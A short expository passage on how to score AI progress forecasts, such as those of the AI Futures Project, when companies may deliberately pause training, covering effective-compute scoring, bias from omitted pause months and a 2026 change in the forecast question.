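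One solution is to score progress against effective compute instead of the calendar. This tests whether a given amount of effective compute produced the expected ability, but not whether companies acquired that compute on schedule. The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading company's training runs, partly to estimate the effect of policies that reduce computation. It could use the simulation to adjust a forecast date for a pause, but then the forecast's score would depend partly on the model it is meant to test.

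Leaving out the paused months would introduce another bias. Companies are more likely to pause when their models have become capable enough to cause serious incidents, so the missing months may come disproportionately from periods of fast progress. But including them without correction would make a deliberate pause look like a natural slowdown, and trend-based forecasters would appear to have overreacted to the fast months before it.

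The change of question also affects older forecasts. The AI Futures Project says that before August 2026 it had not been clear about what it was forecasting. Its documents implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some authors assumed there would be none. Part of any change between its April and August dates could therefore come from the new condition, and anyone testing revisions would mistake that part for a reaction to news.
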